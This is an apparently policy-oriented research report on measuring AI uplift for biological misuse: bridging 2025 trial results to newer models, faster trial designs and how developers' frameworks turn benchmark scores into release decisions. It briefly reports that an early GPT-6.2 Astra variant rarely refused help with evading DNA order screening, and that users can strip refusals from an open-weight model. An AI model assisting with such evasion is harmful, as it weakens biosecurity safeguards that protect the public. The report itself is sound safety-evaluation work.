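Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this with many benchmarks at once in its *Epoch Capabilities Index*. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating the expected score to a model's general capability. It infers each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models that took several benchmarks, and requires at least four benchmark results per model. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

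Each link in such a chain adds error. If every link has an independent standard error of 0.2, a chain of four has a standard error of 0.4, because random errors grow with the square root of the number of links. Systematic errors can grow faster. If developers train each new generation more heavily on the kind of questions in the shared tests, every link overstates progress, and the overstatements add up. A change in how evaluators treat refusals or how much computation they allow per question can also make a link invalid without anyone noticing.

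The old trial anchors this chain by attaching a measured uplift to one point on the scale. To project uplift for a newer model, evaluators also need the slope β, the extra uplift per point of capability:

projected uplift = old uplift + β × distance.

If the errors in the trial and the slope are independent, and the error in the distance is small enough to ignore, then

error² = (error of the trial)² + (distance × error of β)².

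The difference between the arms on the 2025 cloning task has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. This example uses an invented slope of 0.5 points of uplift per index point, with a standard error of 0.25. For a model five index points above the one in the trial, the 95% interval around the projection extends about 12 points either way, barely more than the trial's own interval. For a model 27 index points above, it extends about 18 points either way. Both intervals would be wider if they included individual models' deviations from the line.

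In biology the slope is unknown. If it could be anywhere from 0 to 1, the projected increase over 27 index points could be anywhere from 0 to 27 percentage points. For now, bridging can show that a trial is out of date, but it can't provide an updated result.

Developers could make bridging easier by keeping frozen copies of the models used in trials. Evaluators could then run each new test on those models.

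### How far models have moved since mid-2025

The table gives index scores for four models that participants in the 2025 trial could use, and for several later models. Three of the four were available from the start, and participants received the fourth, GPT-5, about two weeks before the trial ended. The scores up to July 2026 come from Epoch AI's data on the leading models, and the last two come from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

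| Model | Release | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 143.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 version | 145.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 157.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

Claude Fable 5.2 scores 27 points above o3 on Epoch's scale, about the same as the gap between o3 and Claude 2, which was released in July 2023. Applying the 2025 trial to Fable 5.2 is therefore similar to using a trial of Claude 2 to judge o3, which few people would have done. Epoch changed its scoring method in November 2026, but Bogaart and colleagues report that this moved scores by only about one point on average.

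Kimi K3, an open-weight model, now scores ten points above o3, and its developer can't stop users from removing any refusals it has. Stronger filters on Claude or ChatGPT therefore don't bring uplift back to its 2025 level for anyone willing to use an open model.

The index measures general capability, so a rise of 27 points does not necessarily mean an equally large improvement in advice about cloning. Epoch AI notes that specialised models can score low despite being very capable in their field, and that developers can raise a model's score by optimising for particular benchmarks. Models with high scores can also fall short on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tested six models on the organisation's own work tasks, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met its standard for an employee.

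Usefulness also doesn't have to rise linearly with Epoch's index. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete about half the time.

### A projection for the cloning task

For a single task, evaluators can avoid relying on the unknown slope by asking how many of the original failures better advice would have prevented. The cloning task is the best candidate because Rodriguez and colleagues recoded its failures and found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that caused them.

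In the trial, 12 of the 77 people with models completed the task (15.6%). Sixty of the 77 requested materials, and 41% of the 29 people whose design could have worked succeeded at the laboratory work. If a newer model had given all 60 the right fragments and method, and they had succeeded at the laboratory work at the same 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the task.

In the internet arm, 14 of 76 people did (18.4%). Better advice would therefore have turned a deficit of 3 percentage points into a lead of about 14, with a risk ratio of about 1.75. That is a substantial uplift, but about half the 27-point gain the organisers assumed when planning the trial.

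The projection rests on these assumptions:

1. **The newer model advises everyone correctly.** Some of the 60 probably wrote vague prompts or left out the DNA sequences. Newer models cope better with poor prompts, but no model can analyse a file it doesn't have.
2. **Everyone follows the advice.** In the exam study by Chang and colleagues, people often submitted a different answer after the model had given them the right one.
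3. **People who chose wrongly are as good at laboratory work as people who chose correctly.** They were probably less able, so 41% is probably too high for them.
4. **Nobody else starts the task.** The other 17 people never requested materials. A more helpful model might have got some of them started, though at least a few had probably left the study, since 13 people in the model arm dropped out or missed too many sessions.
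5. **The newer model is no better at helping with the laboratory work itself.** In fact it might interpret a photograph or diagnose a failed reaction better than the 2025 models did.
6. **The internet arm stays the same.** This may no longer hold if ordinary web searches return AI-written answers.

The first three assumptions use the most favourable value possible or close to it, so 32% is closer to a ceiling than a forecast. It isn't a strict maximum, because the fourth and fifth leave out ways a newer model could help more. For example, if all 77 people had started and 41% had succeeded, 32 people would have finished. But there is direct evidence that people leave out information and ignore good advice, and none yet on how much a 2026 model improves novices' lab work.

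A more cautious version changes only the 31 people whose designs could not have worked. Let k be the share of them who switch to a workable design, and h the share of those who then succeed. The number of successes is

12 + 31 × k × h.

| Switch to a workable design (k) | Then succeed (h) | Successes out of 77 | Lead over the internet arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 41% | 25 (32%) | 14 points |
| 70% | 30% | 19 (24%) | 6 points |
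| 50% | 20% | 15 (20%) | 1 point |

The two lower rows use invented but plausible values. Under moderately pessimistic assumptions, correcting the models' mistakes raises the model arm only slightly above the internet arm.

The 32% is also uncertain because the 41% comes from only 29 people. Given the confidence interval for the 41% alone, the 32% could be anywhere from 20% to 46%. Once the uncertainty in the internet arm is included, the 95% interval for the 14-point lead is roughly −3 to +30 points. If the true lead were 14 points, a repeat of the trial at the same size would have only a somewhat better than even chance of detecting it.

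The projection also covers only cloning, one of the three core tasks. Four of the 12 people who completed cloning completed all three. If a third of the projected 25 had also done so, about 8 of the 77, or 11%, would have completed all three. The extra 13 people would probably have been less able than the original 12, so the figure might be lower. Forecasters who had seen the 2025 results gave a median forecast of 7% for a repeat in 2026.

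### What changes besides the model

An old trial would be out of date even after a perfect adjustment for the newer model's advice, because people and their other tools change too. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies in biology and in fields such as software and education. The interviewees described users whose skills change with the technology, control groups that are hard to keep free of AI, and models that change during a study. Of the nine problems the interviewees raised, Paskov and colleagues classify only models changing during a study as specific to language models.

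**Users become more skilled.** Hong and colleagues cite a June 2025 survey in which 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT, about double the share in 2023. People who use chatbots every day may learn to supply the right files and question doubtful answers, which would raise assisted scores even if the model stayed the same. The trial gives little support for a large effect, since people with more experience of language models didn't clearly benefit more from access. But people's experience in 2025 was with weaker models, and few could have practised using agents.

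**Control groups can also use AI.** The 2025 trial blocked AI tools in its internet arm, but four of the 76 people in that arm admitted to using them occasionally. Excluding those four didn't change the conclusions. A trial that allowed the AI-written answers in ordinary search results would probably find less uplift than one that blocked them, even if both tested the same model.

Evaluators must choose between comparing a new model with no AI and comparing it with the models people already have. Suppose novices succeed 10% of the time without AI, 20% with last year's models and 30% with a new one. The new model gives 20 points of uplift over no AI but only 10 over last year's models. If a developer regards 15 points as dangerous and always compares with the previous generation, a series of models could add 10 points each without any of them reaching that threshold. A comparison with no AI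 would show the total uplift. The comparison with existing models is still useful for deciding whether withholding one model would make any difference.

Participants in 2025 mostly asked a chatbot questions and followed the answers themselves, so the interaction gap measured then may overstate the gap for an agent that does the computer work itself. Hong and colleagues mention Biomni Lab, a system specialised for biology, as an example of newer tools that make fewer errors in sequence analysis.

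Agents may also help with work that the old trial left out. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified the cloning task, so the results don't cover finding suppliers, setting up equipment or fitting the separate tasks together. Adjusting the 2025 success rates can't show how much a newer system would help with that work.

Better users and agents raise the assisted score, which increases measured uplift, while AI in ordinary searches raises the control score, which reduces it. Measured uplift could even stay level while both groups became much more capable, so evaluators who carry an old result forward should project the assisted and control scores separately, then subtract.

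### Rules on reuse and retesting

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which dates from July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It has a provision for reusing earlier safety assessments. A developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with acceptable risks if three conditions hold:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
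- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- No known difference in the models' design, capabilities, tools or safeguards is likely to increase the risk.

A developer that meets these conditions is exempt from some duties, including the requirement to use independent evaluators. The provision uses the same reasoning as applying a null result to models no more capable than the one already assessed. It does not justify applying the 2025 trial's result to a model that scores well above o3.

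The benchmark comparison is the weak point in applying an old trial's result to a newer model, because two models with the same score can still differ greatly in how much they help novices. A developer could make the comparison more convincing by adding tests built from trial transcripts.

Developers' frameworks have used different triggers for new assessments. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a comprehensive assessment when a model became notably more capable on automated tests in risky areas. It defined this as a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation also triggered an assessment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered every new frontier model. It also covered significant changes in how the company deployed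 an existing model, such as releasing its weights, if the change meant the earlier capability report no longer reasonably applied.

Anthropic's triggers depend on how much a model differs from the last one assessed, and OpenAI's also cover new ways of using the same model. Neither framework set a date or an amount of change after which a human trial's result no longer applies. They also had no trigger for changes outside the company, such as novices becoming more skilled or a rival's open-weight model changing what people can do without the developer's product.

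Researchers could fill part of this gap by stating in advance when their result would stop applying to newer models. The condition might be a given increase on a capability index, a change from chat to agents, or correct advice on a set of decisions that the tested models got wrong. Once a newer model meets that last condition, nobody should cite the old null result as evidence about it. By that standard, the 2025 cloning result already no longer applies to the 2026 models that choose the right fragments and method.

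## Running human trials fast enough to keep up with model releases

A new trial is needed once an earlier result no longer applies to current models, and the 2025 laboratory trial shows how long one can take. A team of four spent more than a year on it, including the time to design and pilot the tasks, get ethics approval and recruit participants. Hong and colleagues held the first session on June 26, 2025 and the last on August 22. Participants had GPT-5 for only the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last five. The paper came out on February 18, 2026, 237 days after the first session.

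### How old the newest evidence would be

Suppose researchers started a trial like this every six months, each time with the best models available on the first day. If L is the time from first session to publication and T is the time between starts (here six months), a trial's models are at least L old when its results come out, and those results remain the newest evidence for another T. The age of the newest evidence therefore runs from L to L + T, and averages L + T/2.

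With L at 237 days (7.8 months) and T at six months, the newest published evidence would always be about models roughly 8 to 14 months old. Since early 2024, the typical leading model has kept its lead for about seven weeks. At that rate, a new model would have taken the lead roughly five to nine times over those 8 to 14 months.

| Change to the 2025 schedule | Age of newest evidence | Average age |
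|---|---|---|
| None, with a trial every six months | 8 to 14 months | 11 months |
| Halve the laboratory phase to four weeks | 7 to 13 months | 10 months |
| Start a trial every three months | 8 to 11 months | 9 months |
| Publish 30 days after the last session | 3 to 9 months | 6 months |
| Publish within 30 days and start every three months | 3 to 6 months | 4 months |

The 180 days between the last session and publication made up three quarters of L, so that stage is the most worth shortening. Halving the laboratory phase would save only a month, and fewer novices would finish in a trial that already had too few successes. Hong and colleagues suggest that future participants may need more time.

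Time spent preparing a trial doesn't make its results more dated as long as researchers choose the models last, but it limits how often one team can start a trial. A repeat trial could reuse the tasks and avoid some first-time problems, such as on the second day of the 2025 trial, when the organisers had to relax the rule for moving on from the pipetting task because so few people were passing.

Researchers could do much of the final stage's work in advance. Hong and colleagues registered their statistical plan after the trial had started, and changed the threshold for success in virus production after the last session, though before anyone analysing the data knew who was in which arm. A second trial could settle both the plan and the threshold before it starts. The team could also write the analysis program early and have outsiders test it on invented data, which would also help catch coding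 errors. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of serious coding errors in about a quarter of articles, even in fields that require authors to share data and code.

The main results could go to developers and governments within weeks, and the explanation could follow. An advisory board had to authorise publication in 2025, so it would need to agree in advance on what a brief summary of results may contain. Language models could also do a first sort of the transcripts, as long as people check a sample.

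### Righetti's twice-yearly trials

Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release, so even a trial with instant results would usually come too late. In his essay for METR, Righetti therefore proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year at first. Developers would keep running automated tests on every model, and the trials would check whether those tests are still valid.

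The proposal assumes that a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release, and that a few months of higher risk are tolerable because misuse is unlikely. Righetti says this reasoning fails when nobody can undo the release, too much could go wrong between trials, or the next trial is too far away.

Validating a test with two trials a year would be slow, because establishing even a strong correlation between score and uplift takes about 16 models. If each trial gives a single result for a mix of models, as in 2025, getting 16 results would take eight years. If each trial measured four models separately, it would take two years. A badly wrong prediction can show up much sooner, since one large trial is enough to contradict a forecast of a very large uplift.

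### A continuous trial

Righetti suggests in a footnote that, when decision-makers need constant evidence, researchers could keep recruiting new participants and observe their performance as new models come out.

The 2025 laboratory had room for 153 people over eight weeks. At the same capacity, a continuous trial would enroll about 19 people a week, or 1,000 a year. About 134 people would join during the seven weeks that a typical model leads. Half would be controls, leaving 67 to use each model, nearly as many as the 77 who used one in 2025.

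Such a trial would cover every leading model but wouldn't produce final results much faster. Recruiting for one model would take seven weeks, the last person to join would need another eight to finish, and reporting might take a month. The newest evidence would then be about four and a half to six months old, no better than with quarterly trials that report within 30 days. Quarterly trials would also need only about 600 participants a year, though they would miss any model that became a leading one and was overtaken between two starts.

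Rolling recruitment also creates problems that a single batch avoids. Students are free in summer and working people may not be, so the mix of participants changes with the seasons. Researchers should therefore compare each model only with controls who joined in the same weeks. Beginners would share the building with people in their seventh week, who could tell them what works. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested several remedies for leaks between groups, including staggered schedules and an "amnesty" after the study, when participants can admit without penalty that they broke the rules.

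Researchers who watch results arrive may also be tempted to stop the trial when they look interesting. If a model has no effect and the researchers test for one at the usual 5% level after each fifth of the data, they will find a "significant" effect about 14% of the time. The standard solution is to choose a stricter threshold for each test before the trial begins.

Kelly and colleagues want a significance threshold of 0.5% for any novel causal claim, even when the data are analysed only once. Keeping an 80% chance of detecting a given effect then takes about 70% more participants than at the 5% level. Such a strict threshold suits a scientific claim better than a safety precaution, for which equivalence testing would be more useful.

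### Platform trials and shared control groups

Medical researchers have a more disciplined form of continuous trial, the adaptive platform trial. They write one standing protocol with a common control group, then add and drop treatments by rules set in advance. The British RECOVERY trial of Covid-19 treatments enrolled its first patient in March 2020 and compared several drugs with usual care. In June its investigators announced that dexamethasone, a steroid, reduced deaths. They could move that quickly because they had thousands of patients and a short-term outcome, death within 28 days.

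Organisers could add each new model to an uplift trial as another arm by amending the approved protocol, which should be quicker than designing a new study. A safety team would mostly drop models because newer ones had replaced them, whereas doctors mostly drop drugs that don't work. The team would keep one older model in the trial to link results from different years.

Changing a trial in response to results is harder when the outcome takes a long time to measure. At 19 people a week, about 150 would join before the first participants finished their eight weeks, so decisions about arms would have to use an earlier outcome. Hong and colleagues registered a partial goal for each task, such as getting cells through one generation instead of three. Goals like this could be used as the earlier outcome if reaching them predicts final success.

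A shared control group also reduces the number of participants needed. Suppose researchers have 450 people and want to test four models. Four separate two-arm trials would put about 56 people in each group. With a shared control group, each model could have 75 people and the control group 150. When k arms share a control group, the best size for it is about √k times the size of one arm. If 30% of people succeed with a model and 20% without, sharing controls reduces the standard error of each uplift estimate from 8.1 percentage points to 6.2. Separate trials would need about 70% more people to match that precision.

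The drawback is that if the control group happens to do badly, all four models will look more dangerous than they are. Extra arms are also harder to organise, because people with different models could compare answers if they shared a room. In 2025 the two arms worked in separate spaces. Each new arm also takes people from the others unless the organisers recruit more.

### Short tasks and standing pools

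Participants in the 2025 trial spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory. In the same number of hours, 2,800 people could each do an eight-hour task. If the two groups' success rates were 30% and 20%, the standard error of the uplift would be 1.6 percentage points, compared with 7 for a trial the size of the 2025 one. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that a short task also leaves less time for the model to change or for controls to cheat.

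But people can't learn to keep cells alive in a day. A short task leaves out practice, failed attempts and the gradual build-up of small mistakes, all of which affected the results in 2025. The short task is therefore another proxy, closer to the laboratory outcome than a benchmark is, and it still needs calibration. Researchers could start each long trial with the short task and check whether the models that help most on the first day also help most after eight weeks.

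Even a short experiment can go out of date if it is published slowly. Wendering (2025), in *Lessons from an AI Sprint*, discusses a three-day experiment in which 22 early-career researchers improved manuscripts with or without AI. Better models were available by the time the article appeared. Wendering calls for recurring events with similar criteria and a shared public dataset. Ten such events would also increase the sample to 220 participants.

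A standing pool of volunteers would save recruitment time. The organisers could screen people in advance, measure their reasoning ability and train some of them to use new models well. But people who have taken part in one trial are no longer novices in the next, and they remember what a model taught them. Suppose novices succeed 20% of the time without the model and 30% with it, and half of the second round's controls used the model in the first round. If those people still succeed 30% of the time without it, the control score rises to 25% and the measured uplift falls from 10 points to 5, although the model helps novices as much as before.

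One interviewee warned Paskov and colleagues that, even without this carry-over, the same people will perform differently six months later because they have become more used to language models. For laboratory trials, it is safest to use a pool as a waiting list from which each person takes part once. Repeat participation is more defensible for short tasks if researchers have many versions of equal difficulty and never assign former model users to the control condition.

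### Developers who refuse to work without AI

METR had a different recruitment problem in software. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and the researchers randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

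The second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR believes that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026 but regards the new estimates as very weak evidence of how much. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the refusals. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. The trial was therefore missing many of the people and tasks for which AI was most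 useful, so its estimates probably understate the speedup. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to report how long each task took.

The change from 19% slower to 18% faster can't be attributed to better models alone. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis of the first trial, estimates what repeat trials might find if effects varied between them as much as they do in medicine and economics. Even without any progress in AI, the results range from 55% less time to 193% more. This is another reason to test old and new models side by side in one trial.

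Biology trials haven't yet had the same trouble. In the 2025 trial, 12 of the 76 people in the internet arm dropped out or missed too many sessions, compared with 13 of the 77 with models. There was therefore no sign that people left because they couldn't use AI. But the trial admitted only people who would accept either arm. As more people come to rely on AI, fewer may agree to go eight weeks without it, and those who do will be less typical. It would be worse if more people dropped out of one arm after random assignment, because the two groups would no longer be comparable.

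METR (2026) lists six alternatives, some of which would work better than others for misuse trials. Observing people at work is useful for software, but researchers can't follow ordinary novices making viruses. Questionnaires rely on people's judgement of how much AI helped them, which METR found unreliable in its first trial. Automated tests of agents need no participants but bring back the original calibration problem. Random assignment by person instead of by task, which biology trials already use, stops participants from holding back tasks but not from refusing to join. Shorter, more intense experiments and fixed tasks set by the researchers transfer most easily to misuse trials.

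### METR's fixed-task pilot

In a pilot that METR published on November 30, 2026, people used either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 to speed up an AI training program. This design combines those two ideas, and it also avoids refusals because everyone gets a model.

People with Fable 5 got as far in 4.4 hours as people with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because everyone makes measurable progress, this method can get more information from each person than counting successes and failures. METR released the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its main research posts, so the pilot is better evidence that the method is practical than that the speed-up is 1.8-fold.

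The ratio also depends on which level the researchers choose. Suppose people with the older model made nearly all their progress in five hours and then got stuck. People with the newer one might have reached that five-hour level in four hours, a speed-up of only 1.25. Later trials should report the ratio at several levels.

A speed-up also differs from a gain in value. METR (2026) separated the two in a survey published in May, defining speed as the difference in how long tasks take and value as what respondents, their teams or their managers would find valuable. In misuse, finishing in half the time may matter much less than finishing at all. Most novices in the 2025 trial never completed the core tasks, and a speed ratio can't describe a group that doesn't reach the target, so laboratory trials will still have to count successes.

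Above all, the pilot had no group without AI. Suppose people without AI would need 10 hours to match what participants achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6. They would then be 1.25 times as fast with Opus 4.6 and 2.3 times as fast with Fable 5. If they would need 80 hours, they would be 10 times as fast with Opus 4.6 and 18 times as fast with Fable 5. The pilot would show the same 1.8-fold difference between the models in both cases, but in the second case the older model would already be a cause for concern.

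Researchers could solve this by including a group without AI in an occasional larger trial of the same task. If that trial found people three times as fast with Opus 4.6 as without AI, the estimate for Fable 5 would be about 5.4 times. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if both trials measure how long similar people take to reach the same level. The resulting estimate also combines the errors of both trials.

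Anthropic has also compared a new model with the recorded times of two earlier human teams, which takes even less work because it needs no new participants. On the four tasks that both teams had completed, the team without Claude took 361 minutes in total and the team with Claude took 181. Claude Opus 4.7 later took 9 minutes and 35 seconds working alone. This comparison doesn't measure how fast people would be with Opus 4.7, though. And because there was only one team in each condition, the twofold difference between the human teams could be due to who was on them.

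### Frozen models and phased releases

All these designs are easier to interpret if each model stays the same throughout the trial. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues about planning a cybersecurity study with a public model that later began refusing far more requests under the same name, when the older version was no longer available. If an update reaches all participants at once, the comparison between arms can remain fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. With rolling recruitment, early and late participants would use different versions.

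Interviewees want developers to guarantee that model versions won't change during a study, label every version and configuration, and give researchers secure access to saved copies. Kelly and colleagues also recommend fixing the version. Hong and colleagues instead added new models as they came out, which kept the trial more current but made it less clear what the trial measured. A platform trial can avoid that choice by freezing the model in each arm and opening a new arm for each new model.

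Some studies might need no recruitment. Companies often release a product in stages because they can't serve everyone at once, and one interviewee called this an underused opportunity. If technical limits decide who gets a model first, researchers can compare early users with people still waiting. The comparison is much weaker if paying customers come first, because they may be more skilled or motivated. For biological misuse, phased releases could at most reveal effects on legitimate work, such as how quickly laboratory beginners learn a routine technique. Developers would also have to keep the waiting group from using rival models.

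Another interviewee suggested using AI agents as extra participants in pilot studies. Agents can find ambiguous instructions or scoring loopholes within hours, before any volunteer arrives. They are less useful for judging how hard a task is for people, which the organisers of the 2025 trial badly underestimated. Hong and colleagues recommend larger pilots with people to estimate difficulty correctly. Laboratory tasks need human pilots because a chatbot or coding agent can't show how often a beginner will contaminate a dish.

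## Using calibrated scores in release decisions

Even if human uplift trials ran every quarter and reported within a month, the newest results would be three to six months old. Developers therefore have to base most release decisions on test scores and decide in advance what action each score should lead to. Their published frameworks are much clearer about what happens when a model crosses a threshold than about why the threshold was set at that level.

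### OpenAI's scalable evaluations and deep dives

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) combines two kinds of evidence. OpenAI runs "scalable evaluations", automated tests that stand in for dangerous capabilities, on every new frontier model. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have the capability. "Deep dives" are slower and can include expert probing, outside assessments and wet-lab studies. When OpenAI announced the framework, it said it would use deep dives to check whether the automated tests measure the right things, which is close to calibration as this report uses the term.

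The framework has two levels for biology. A model counts as High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It counts as Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can do all the work itself once connected to laboratory equipment. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

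OpenAI measures a model's uplift against the tools people had in 2021, before ChatGPT. The equivalent in a trial is a control arm without AI. Because the baseline is fixed, a developer can't clear a series of models for release by comparing each one only with the last.

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the scores. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation. It also considers how sound the tests are, so its conclusion doesn't depend on the scores alone. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

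If every score is below its threshold, the group may skip the deep dive. Deep dives will then mostly follow high scores, and OpenAI will rarely find out about dangerous models that its tests missed. Medical researchers call this verification bias. Patients who test negative seldom get the more thorough examination, so the test seems to miss fewer cases than it does. To learn how often its tests miss dangerous models, OpenAI would have to run deep dives on some models that scored below the thresholds.

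The framework dates from April 2025, and no newer version appears to be public. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was working on one.

### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

Anthropic considers automated tests and human trials together to reach an overall judgement. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy gives less weight to yes-or-no thresholds and more to total risk.

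The Mythos Preview results show why a judgement was necessary. The model scored 57.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, far above the experts' score, and 0.81 and 0.94 on two long-form virology tasks with a benchmark of 0.80. But people who used it to write a virology protocol still made an average of 4.3 critical errors, and nobody produced a complete protocol. A reader would have concluded from the automated scores alone that the model had crossed the threshold, but would have been fairly reassured by the trial alone.

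Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines critical capability levels for biological and other misuse. Version 3.1 came out in April 2026 and, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, added lower "tracked" levels that trigger an assessment before a model reaches a critical level. ConductAtlas, which summarises company policies, reports that a model with critical capabilities needs a safety case before general release. A safety case is a reasoned argument that the developer has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, and a company governance body must approve it.

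A safety case could combine a benchmark score, a human uplift trial and an estimate of how the two are related. However, most of the biological evaluations that Ho and Berg counted at Google DeepMind were benchmarks. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind based its harm scenarios on literature, case studies, expert surveys and internal judgement, and called the resulting estimates highly uncertain. No comparable account of the biology decision for Gemini 4 appears to be public.

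### What recent biology decisions rested on

OpenAI's September 2026 decision on GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example of automated tests determining the outcome. OpenAI used four tests for the High level. The table shows each threshold and Astra's score, first with refusals counted as failures and then as successes.

| Test | Threshold | Refusals as failures | Refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
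| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, short answers | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds when refusals were counted as successes, and as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High. OpenAI thinks the last two tests in the table, both among those where Astra exceeded the threshold, may be saturated, and is considering retiring them. Retiring both would leave Astra above the threshold on one test and below it on the other.

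All four thresholds are based on experts' responses, using either their 80th-percentile score or their most common answers. OpenAI connects these thresholds to novices' success by hypothesizing that laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main obstacles for novices. It also considered earlier wet-lab studies and said that new ones might change its conclusion, but didn't specify what result would do so.

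The decision that Astra was not Critical also rested on automated tests. In four tasks, the model had to predict the results of laboratory experiments, most of them unpublished, and it fell short of the threshold on each. It came closest on a task about a virus shell used in gene therapy, where the correlation between predicted and measured results was 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI said the thresholds for the other three tasks were hard to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The decision is a rule-out, the least demanding of the four claims a score can support, but no human trial supports it.

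EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that OpenAI again chose the High level for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which were released in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests OpenAI used to assess each level from "additional informational assessments". Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes several exploratory tests from the same card. In one, the model predicts which hypotheses 21 unpublished experimental results will support, and in another it carries out simulated laboratory work. It is sensible to try out a test before using it to make decisions, because researchers can compare its scores with human results while the developer has little reason to influence the scores.

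SecureBio, an outside tester, had less than three weeks to evaluate GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it first had access on October 26, and its final report was dated November 13, four days before release. SecureBio found no distinct step change in biological capability. Its most important finding was that an early variant, tested without the outer filters, rarely refused requests for help evading DNA order screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused all of them. A capability score would not have revealed this problem, so a release decision also needs tests of the safeguards.

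Anthropic relied more on people. It uses two levels, CB-1 for help with known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as CB-1 and judged that it fell short of CB-2, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, agrees that the model was unlikely to have reached CB-2. But the reviewers found that the decision depended mostly on expert judgement, possibly from fewer than ten people, with only three assessing chemical weapons. They knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026, and no outside group had checked the conclusion. Experts can find serious weaknesses in a model's advice by probing it, but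 they can't measure uplift without a control group.

None of these documents reports a measured relation between test scores and uplift. OpenAI comes closest by treating wet-lab studies as evidence that could overturn its test results.

### From a score to a probability

Suppose that 10% of new models would give dangerous uplift, meaning more than a limit that the developer has set. An automated test flags 90% of those models and half of the rest. Among 1,000 models, the results would be:

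| Result | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Probability that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 450 | 90 / 540 = 16.7% |
| Passed | 10 | 450 | 10 / 460 = 2.2% |

A pass lowers the probability from 10% to about 2%, while a flag raises it only to about 17%. The reason is easier to see in odds:

odds after the test = odds before × (share of dangerous models with this result / share of other models with it).

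The odds before the test are 1 to 9. A flag multiplies them by 1.8 (0.9 / 0.5), and a pass multiplies them by 0.2 (0.1 / 0.5). A pass is therefore much stronger evidence than a flag, which is why such tests were useful while some models still passed them.

Calibration would supply the 90% and the 50%, though nobody has measured either figure for a real biology test. The 10% would have to come from trials of similar models or from forecasts.

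As models improve, more of them exceed the threshold, whether or not they are dangerous. The next table keeps the 10% fixed and changes only how often the test flags dangerous and non-dangerous models.

| Dangerous models flagged | Others flagged | Models that pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 46% | 2.2% | 16.7% |
| 98% | 90% | 9% | 2.2% | 10.8% |
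| 100% | 100% | 0% | No model passes | 10% |

In the second row, a pass is as reassuring as before, but few models get one. In the last row, every model is flagged, so the probability stays at 10%. Treating every model as dangerous may still be the right policy, but developers who do so are relying on what they believed before the test, because the score added no evidence. The 10% may also be out of date, since a figure that was reasonable for 2025 models could be too low for current ones.

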